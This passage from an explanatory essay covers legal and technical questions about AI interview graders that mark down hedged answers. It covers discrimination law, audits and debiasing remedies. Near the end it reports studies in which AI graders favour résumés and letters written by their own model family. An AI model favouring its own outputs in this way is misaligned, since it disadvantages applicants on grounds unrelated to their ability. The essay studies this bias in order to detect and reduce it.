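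A flat deduction doesn't meet this test, even if its designers had read that women hedge more. In constitutional cases, the Supreme Court has held that a policy shows a discriminatory purpose only if it was chosen *because of* its effect on women, not merely *in spite of* that effect. An employer that learned about the gap and kept the deduction because it wanted fewer women would be discriminating intentionally, but a claimant would need evidence of that motive.

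That evidence might be a remark in an email if the interviewer is human, but for a model it would more likely be a matched-pair test that varies the stated sex as well as the hedges. The model's own explanations of its scores would be weaker evidence.

### Indirect discrimination in the EU and Britain

In Europe, a claimant would start with indirect discrimination. The EU's 2006 directive on equal treatment of women and men covers an apparently neutral "provision, criterion or practice" that would put one sex at a particular disadvantage. The employer must then show that the practice has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. Britain's Equality Act 2010 uses similar language and requires the employer to show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

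The British case of *Essop v Home Office* (2017) would help her. Civil servants had to pass a skills assessment to become eligible for promotion. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and there was about a one in a thousand chance of such a gap arising by luck. Nobody knew what caused the gap, but the Home Office argued that the candidates had to explain why the test put them at a disadvantage.

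The UK Supreme Court disagreed. A claimant must show that the practice causes the group's disadvantage and that she suffered that disadvantage herself, but she doesn't have to show why the practice causes it. The practice doesn't have to disadvantage everyone in the group. An employer can defeat an individual's claim by showing that she failed for some other reason, such as not preparing for the test or not finishing it.

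The claimant could therefore challenge the score as a whole without first establishing whether women hedge more, or whether they do so from courtesy or doubt. If she challenges only the deduction for hedges, she has to show that it disadvantages women, and the employer can reply that she would have failed even without it. The broader claim is easier to prove, but the narrower one would make the employer's justification look weaker.

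The size of the gap could still be a problem. In the *Seymour-Smith* case (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years' service. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The court thought the difference didn't look considerable, but added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time. The House of Lords later found by a majority that the gap was large enough, but held that the government had justified the rule.

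The 2006 directive uses a different test, "particular disadvantage", so *Seymour-Smith* is only a guide. It does suggest that the claimant should look for results from several years and vacancies. She should also expect an argument about how to present them. Women passed the model's screening at 0.82 times the rate of men, but the difference sounds much less serious when stated as failure rates, which were 91% for women and 89% for men.

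Once she has shown a disadvantage, European law is more favourable to her than American law. The employer has to show that the deduction is necessary, including that a less harmful method wouldn't do, whereas under Title VII she has to prove that a better alternative exists. Wanting engineers who can explain their work is a legitimate aim, but the employer would struggle to show that it needs to penalise "I think" to find them, since an assessor can judge whether an explanation is accurate and easy to follow.

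### Getting the evidence

An applicant seldom knows how a model scored her, let alone how it scored everyone else. In the *Danfoss* case (1989), the Court of Justice considered a pay system in which employees couldn't tell how the employer had set their wages. It held that if women earned less on average, the employer had to prove that the system didn't discriminate. The case was about pay, but the reasoning also fits an unexplained interview score.

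Individual applicants have a harder time proving discrimination. A German company twice rejected Galina Meister, a Russian-born software engineer, and wouldn't reveal whether it had hired someone else. In 2012, the Court of Justice held that she had no right to that information, but that a national court could take the refusal into account when deciding whether there was enough evidence of discrimination to require an answer from the employer.

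She could also rely on EU data protection law. In 2025, the same court held that a person subject to an automated credit decision was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles used to reach it. If that also applies to an interview score, an employer couldn't refuse to explain the score or simply hand over the algorithm. But an explanation of her own result wouldn't include the pass rates for women and men.

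The EU AI Act should eventually produce more evidence. It classes software that evaluates job candidates as high-risk. Developers must examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, keep technical records and provide for human oversight. Employers must tell candidates when they use such software. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for hiring systems. The discrimination claim doesn't depend on when these duties take effect.

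Since February 2025, the Act has banned most systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, and the Commission's guidelines extend this to recruitment. The ban would normally cover software that claims to detect nervousness in an applicant's voice, but not software that marks down "perhaps" in a transcript, because written words are not biometric data.

### Could the algorithm discriminate directly?

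Direct discrimination by sex has almost no defence in British or EU law, so the claimant would win much more easily if the deduction counted as direct. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that lawyers have been too quick to treat biased algorithms as indirect discrimination. They think some algorithmic proxies should count as direct discrimination, even though nobody intended the result.

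Courts have found direct discrimination in rules that never mentioned sex but tracked it exactly. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of pensionable age swim free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife of the same age did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct discrimination, although the council had only wanted to help pensioners.

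Hedging is a poor guide to a speaker's sex, unlike pensionable age, so a flat deduction for it is very unlikely to count as direct sex discrimination.

The argument applies better to a grader that infers from hedges and other clues that a writer is a woman and marks her down for being one. Sex would then be part of the reason for the low score. British law also protects people whom a discriminator wrongly believes to have a characteristic, so a man who hedged a lot might have a claim if the software had classified him as a woman. A court would first have to accept that a calculation inside a model can count as a belief, which is a bigger step than the one in *James*.

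### Accent and language

Courts have more experience with accents, which they usually treat as a question of national origin or race. Manuel Fragante, who had emigrated from the Philippines, came first out of 721 people in a civil service test for a clerk's job in Honolulu. The city rejected him after interviewers found his accent hard to understand. In 1989, a federal appeals court sided with the city, because the clerk would spend much of the day answering questions from the public. The court also warned that accent is an easy excuse for discrimination, so courts should look closely at whether the accent interferes with the work.

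Five years earlier, another appeals court had ruled for Donaciano Carino, a Filipino dental technician whom the University of Oklahoma had demoted from supervisor. His accent did not prevent him from doing the job. If judges treated hedging the same way, they would ask whether "sort of" stopped a software engineer from being understood, and in the answer about the slow web page it clearly didn't. But the comparison is limited because a foreign accent is strong evidence of where someone comes from, so penalising it can point to intentional discrimination in a way that penalising hedges does not.

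Employers might argue that anyone can stop saying "I think". A similar argument succeeded in *Garcia v. Spun Steak* (1993), where a meat company required its workers to speak English on the job. The court held that the rule didn't significantly harm bilingual workers because they could choose to comply. However, people choose a language more consciously than they hedge, and someone concentrating on a technical question may not notice their hedges. The Supreme Court also didn't excuse Duke Power's diploma requirement on the ground that workers could have gone back to school.

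The EEOC presumed in its 1980 guidelines that some English-only rules were unlawful. According to National Law Review, the agency planned to rescind those guidelines in 2026, on the ground that an employee has to prove that a specific practice has a disparate impact. Employees could still bring accent claims under the statute if the guidelines were rescinded.

In Britain, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held in *Carozzi v University of Hertfordshire* (2024) that comments about an employee's accent can be harassment related to race, even if the person making them had no racial motive. An accent can be an important part of someone's national or ethnic identity, but it would be much harder to say that hedging is an important part of someone's identity as a woman or a man.

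Software may also fail to recognise words spoken with an accent. In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint on behalf of a Deaf Indigenous woman whom the software company Intuit had turned down for promotion after a video interview on the HireVue platform. The complaint alleged that automated speech recognition works less well for deaf speakers and for speakers of some non-standard kinds of English. Her feedback included advice to practise "active listening". HireVue denied that Intuit had used an AI assessment, so the dispute was partly about whether software had scored her.

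## Can the penalty be found and removed?

An employer can find out fairly cheaply whether a grader marks candidates down for hedging. Removing the penalty is harder. Telling a model to ignore hedging helps with only some models. Retraining has reduced the penalty much more, but nobody has shown that the retrained graders still judge candidates well.

### Auditing a grader

An audit starts with matched pairs of answers, made by adding hedges to plain answers and removing them from real candidates' answers. Adding hedges lets the auditor control their number, so comparing versions with one, two and four hedges gives an estimate of *p*, the deduction per hedge. Removing them shows how the grader treats the hedges candidates use, at the rate they use them.

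Models can give the same text different scores, so the auditor should score each version several times. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), nine models scored each application four times. The scores typically varied by half a point or less on a ten-point scale.

Two other edits serve as controls. A paraphrase that keeps the hedges shows whether rewriting alone changes the score. Adding or removing content shows whether the score depends on substance. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tests this by adding up to three preferred qualifications to a résumé or removing up to three required ones. Without the second control, a grader that gave every answer 3 out of 5 would pass the audit.

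People then need to check that the edits changed only the style. Kharchenko and colleagues read each pair side by side, but still published a pair in which "my greatest strength" had become "one of my strengths". Zhou, Huang and colleagues checked more formally in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026). They had a model rewrite pairs of answers so that, for example, the worse answer sounded assertive and the better one didn't. Two PhD students independently judged whether the better answer was still better in 100 rewritten pairs, ignoring the added feature. After discussing their disagreements, they agreed that it was in 97 pairs. Only 16 of the 100 pairs concerned assertiveness, and 15 of those passed.

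The people checking interview answers should know the subject, since a layperson might not notice when a hedge makes a technical statement more accurate. Even an expert's approval doesn't show that real candidates who hedge know as much as those who don't.

Matched pairs measure the penalty, but to measure the gap between women and men, the auditor needs real answers grouped by sex. The auditor can score each transcript twice, once as spoken and once without the hedges. If women use 22 hedges and men 20, and the grader deducts 0.1 points for each, removing them raises women's scores by 2.2 points and men's by 2.0, so hedging accounts for 0.2 points of the gap. Any gap that remains could come from experience, the content of the answers or some other habit of speech.

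Scoring each transcript twice also reduces the number of candidates needed. With one score each, detecting the 0.027-point gap estimated earlier would take about 5,400 women and 5,400 men if scores have a standard deviation of half a point. With two, about 860 of each would be enough if the effect of removing the hedges has a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

Finally, the auditor compares candidates who did equally well on a separate measure of skill, such as a coding task that software marks automatically. If those who hedge more still get lower interview scores, skill at the task can't explain the difference. Supervisors' ratings would be a poor measure because supervisors may dislike hedging too. Even a good test is imprecise, so two people with the same result may differ in skill, and their hedging may reflect some of that difference.

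### Why swapping names misses the penalty

Many audits change only the name on an application, from a man's to a woman's. Suppose a grader deducts *p* points for each hedge, whoever the applicant is. An answer with *h* hedges that would otherwise score *q* then gets *q* − *ph* under either name. The difference between the two scores is zero however large *p* is, so the audit can detect only deductions that depend on the name.

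Zhou and colleagues tested 18 graders for sensitivity to assertive wording and, separately, to statements of gender. They counted how often a grader that had chosen the better of two answers switched to the worse one after an edit. Prometheus 7B, a model trained specifically for grading, switched 68.4% of the time when the worse answer became more assertive and the better one less so. It switched 27.8% of the time when the researchers added a statement of gender to the better answer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 5.9% and 10.3%.

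Prometheus was by far the most sensitive to assertiveness, but three other graders were more sensitive to gender. An employer who chose a grader by the gender test alone could therefore pick one whose scores depend heavily on style. The gender test is also imperfect, because an irrelevant sentence such as "I am a woman" could lower the score whichever gender it mentions.

### Three attempts to remove the penalty

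Kharchenko and colleagues tried three remedies on the models from their interview experiment. They began with an instruction that asked the grader to consider whether hedging had influenced a low rating, and to give equally strong answers the same rating. They then added three pairs of equivalent answers and asked the grader to explain its reasoning before scoring. Finally, they fine-tuned the models, which means training them further, to treat hedged and plain answers alike. The table gives the gap between plain and hedged answers, in points on the five-point scale:

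| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Instruction, examples and reasoning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 0.605 | 0.630 | 0.550 | not tried |
| DeepSeek R1 (1.5B) | 0.390 | 0.220 | 0.290 | 0.029 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.645 | 0.585 | 0.725 | 0.245 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.635 | 0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.300 | 1.115 | 0.955 | not tried |
| OLMoE | 0.640 | 0.715 | 0.160 | 0.615 |
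| Phi-4 | 0.530 | 0.365 | 0.295 | 0.205 |

The instruction reduced the average gap by 11%, but the gap grew for Command R+ and OLMoE. With only twenty interviews in each style, some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. Examples and reasoning reduced the average by a further 13%, but almost all of that came from OLMoE, and the average across the other six models stayed at about 0.58. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B ended up with larger gaps than they had with no remedy. Llama 3.3 70B's gap shrank at each step but remained larger than any other model's original gap.

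Some of the example pairs are not really equivalent. In one, the plain candidate has researched the company and "learned about your recent expansion", while the hedged candidate believes they "saw something about a recent expansion". A grader that learned to treat these answers alike would ignore a difference in preparation.

Fine-tuning worked best, though not as well as the headline figure of 66% suggests. That figure compares seven models before fine-tuning with only the five that the researchers were able to train. For those five, the average gap fell by 59%, from 0.551 to 0.228. OLMoE barely changed, possibly because the researchers trained it with reduced settings, although Phi-4 improved a lot under the same limitation. They couldn't train Llama 3.3 70B, the model with the largest penalty.

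The bigger problem is what they trained the models to do. Fine-tuning made this quantity as small as possible:

0.5 × (difference in scores)² + 0.5 × (difference in rating probabilities) + 0.2 × (difference in internal representations)² + 0.01 × (sum of the squared scores)

The formula uses the differences in score between the hedged and plain versions of an answer, and it doesn't reward a grader for distinguishing good answers from bad ones. In principle, a model could minimise it by giving every answer a 1. That probably didn't happen, but Kharchenko and colleagues report no test of whether the fine-tuned models could still recognise a good answer.

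### When instructions go too far

In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee and colleagues also tried changing the prompts. Some changes made graders less sensitive to expressions of uncertainty, but none solved the problem.

A stricter instruction might remove more of the penalty, but it could also make a grader ignore real differences. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports this effect for citations. Graders saw pairs of answers that reached the same correct conclusion. One answer explained every step, while the other left out or weakened a step but displayed its sources. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 pairs.

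The researchers then told the graders, in increasingly strict terms, to ignore citations. Under the second-strictest instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and called the rest ties. Under the strictest, which they intended as a stress test, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer only 2% of the time. Yet the graders remained at least 93% accurate when one answer was plainly wrong, so an auditor who checked only such cases would have missed the harm.

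The study didn't test hedges, but the same thing could easily happen with them. A grader told strictly to ignore tentative language might stop distinguishing a candidate who tested a repair from one who only thinks it would work.

A gentler approach is to have the grader make a judgment, criticise it for a named bias and judge again. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), this was the best of three methods for most combinations of model and bias, and it rarely made a grader worse. It raised Gemma 4 26B's accuracy from 76.4% to 91.6% in a test of whether graders prefer long answers. It would be worth trying on hedges because it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

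### Scoring the content

An employer can list what a good answer should contain instead of asking for a general impression. For the slow web page, the list might include finding the cause, making a suitable fix, measuring the result and explaining why it worked. The hedged and plain answers would then earn the same points.

Writing the list in advance also makes scoring more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that models often change their criteria from one pair of answers to another, even for the same question. Having the model write one set of criteria per question substantially reduced the problem.

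The main drawback is the demand on an expert's time, because each question needs its own list and a good answer may include something the expert didn't expect. A list also may not remove the penalty. In the EMBER benchmark, GPT-4o still penalised hedges when it checked responses against a reference answer, which is much like scoring one content point. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests explicitly rewarding appropriate hedging, but calls this only a partial remedy for graders' preference for a confident tone.

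Follow-up questions can help when an answer is ambiguous. *Beyond the Resumé* (2026) describes an automatic interviewer and includes test cases in which an answer sounds weak until the candidate clarifies it. A grader should then withdraw its low assessment.

### Rewriting every answer before scoring

Another remedy is to have a model rewrite every answer in the same plain style before a grader scores it. Zhao and colleagues tested a similar method for citations. The first step recorded each answer's conclusion, reasoning and any missing support, and the second compared these records without the original presentation. Five graders then chose the complete answer at least 96.5% of the time, partly because the first step had already noted what was missing.

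The method cost 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as an ordinary comparison, or about $20 per thousand comparisons. If scoring an interview answer cost the same, 10,000 answers would cost about $200 instead of about $36. The extra expense would deter few employers.

The more serious risk is that the rewrite removes real uncertainty. "I think an index might be the first thing to try" can safely become "an index is the first thing to try". But if "I think this update is safe to install" becomes "this update is safe to install", the candidate seems to have made a promise. The rewrite should record what the candidate has tested and what they are only guessing. People should check a sample of the rewrites, because a model can also omit or misunderstand things.

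### Changing the model

A developer could try to remove sensitivity to hedging from a trained model. The fine-tuning by Kharchenko and colleagues partly does this by bringing the model's internal representations of hedged and plain answers closer together. If the fine-tuning succeeded completely, the grader could no longer tell when a candidate was unsure. Another method, steering, changes a model's activations as it writes, but it damaged the output of the small Llama model that Van Koevering and Field studied.

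Retraining on corrected preferences is more promising because it teaches the grader which answer is better as well as which features to ignore. Zhou and colleagues added wrong answers with attractive features, including assertive wording, to ordinary training data. They then rewarded a grader based on Qwen2.5-7B for choosing the better answer. Averaged over twelve kinds of bias, edits made the grader switch to the worse answer 26.9% of the time before training and 10.8% after. Training without the added examples reduced the rate to 20.7%, so more than a third of the improvement came from ordinary training in grading. Zhou and colleagues don't give a separate figure for assertiveness after training.

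This did little harm to the grader's general ability. On four other benchmarks, it agreed with the correct preferences 0.7 to 3.7 percentage points less often than after ordinary training. But when there were as many special examples as ordinary ones, agreement on one benchmark fell from 61.6% to 53.2%.

The grader may also have overcorrected. After training, it judged 77.4% of the edited pairs correctly but only 72.1% of the originals. Most of the edits gave the attractive feature to the worse answer, so the grader may have learned to penalise that feature instead of ignoring it. The edited pairs may also have been easier, because the researchers kept only those in which another model still picked the better answer. An auditor could test for overcorrection by making the *better* answer more assertive. In hiring, a grader that had overcorrected would mark down people who speak plainly.

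Retraining also requires access to the model and powerful hardware. An employer that rents a grader would usually have to ask the supplier to do it.

### Adjusting the scores

If women score 0.2 points lower on average because they use two more hedges, an employer could add 0.2 points to every woman's score. The averages would match, but the adjustment would not match each person's penalty. A woman who never hedged would gain 0.2 points, while a man who hedged 25 times would still lose 2.5 points. The employer would also need a separate estimate for each kind of job, because the topic can change which sex hedges more. In the United States, adjusting employment test scores by sex is also illegal.

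The employer could instead return the unfair part of the deduction, *p* − *v*, for every hedge, whoever used it. This would help everyone who lost points unfairly, but it depends on good estimates of *p* and *v*. If the employer returned too much, candidates could raise their scores by saying "I think" more often.

### Telling women to stop hedging

Advice to stop hedging is aimed at changing the speaker instead of the evaluator. It may well be good advice for someone about to face a grader that penalises hedges, but it is just as useful to men, so there is little reason to direct it at women. In the earlier example, women would close the gap by dropping two of their 22 hedges, which would gain them 0.2 points. A man who dropped all 20 of his would gain 2 points.

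Advising candidates to hedge less also places the work on the people who are losing points. A candidate has to monitor a largely unconscious habit while answering a technical question, and a woman who succeeds may face backlash from listeners who dislike assertive women. Those who never hear the advice will still lose points. If everyone followed it, employers would lose the hedges that warn them when a candidate is really unsure.

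Better advice for candidates of both sexes is to be specific. "Six seconds" is clearer than "sort of slow", and "I haven't tested this yet" is more informative than "this might work". An employer that knows its grader marks down harmless hedges should still fix the grader, since applicants can't be expected to know about the fault.

### Letting AI rewrite the application

Applicants can also have a chatbot remove the hedges, which may help them further if the same model grades the application. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models favored résumés they had written over equivalent ones by people, even after the researchers accounted for quality. The preference was stronger in larger models. According to Pagan and colleagues, the models in that study chose their own résumés 67% to 82% of the time, and candidates who used the same model as the grader were 23% to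 60% more likely to be shortlisted.

The benefit of using a chatbot depends on which one an applicant uses. Pagan and colleagues had eleven models write cover letters for ten jobs, with 50 candidates per job, and nine of those models graded the letters. Every CV had the same gender-neutral name. When graders saw the CV as well as the letter, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash won 56% of their comparisons with other models' letters. Letters by Llama 3.1 8B, which people can run free on a laptop, won 36%.

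In the worst case, the 25 stronger candidates for a job used Llama and the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of the stronger candidates lost their place in the top half because of the choice of model. About two more would have lost their place even if everyone had used the same model, because the letters and the graders' inconsistency moved some people up or down. Most pairings had smaller effects, and the graders' preferences for particular writers were much weaker when they could see the CV.

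All nine graders gave higher scores to letters with more words associated with dominance, although similarity to the job advertisement mattered most. Dominant wording is not the same as an absence of hedges, and the study didn't vary it separately. But the result suggests that applicants who choose a chatbot with a forceful style may gain an advantage unrelated to their ability. Applicants who write their own letters could be at a larger disadvantage, though the experiment included no human-written letters.

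A rewrite can also exaggerate an applicant's claims, for example by changing "I helped with the repair" to "I led the repair". Even an accurate rewrite hides how the applicant writes and what they are unsure about. Pagan and colleagues cite Galdin and Silbert, who studied Freelancer.com and found that widespread AI writing made applications less informative and that highly able workers were hired 19% less often as a result. If employers respond by relying more on live interviews, candidates will have to answer in their own words, and many will hedge again.
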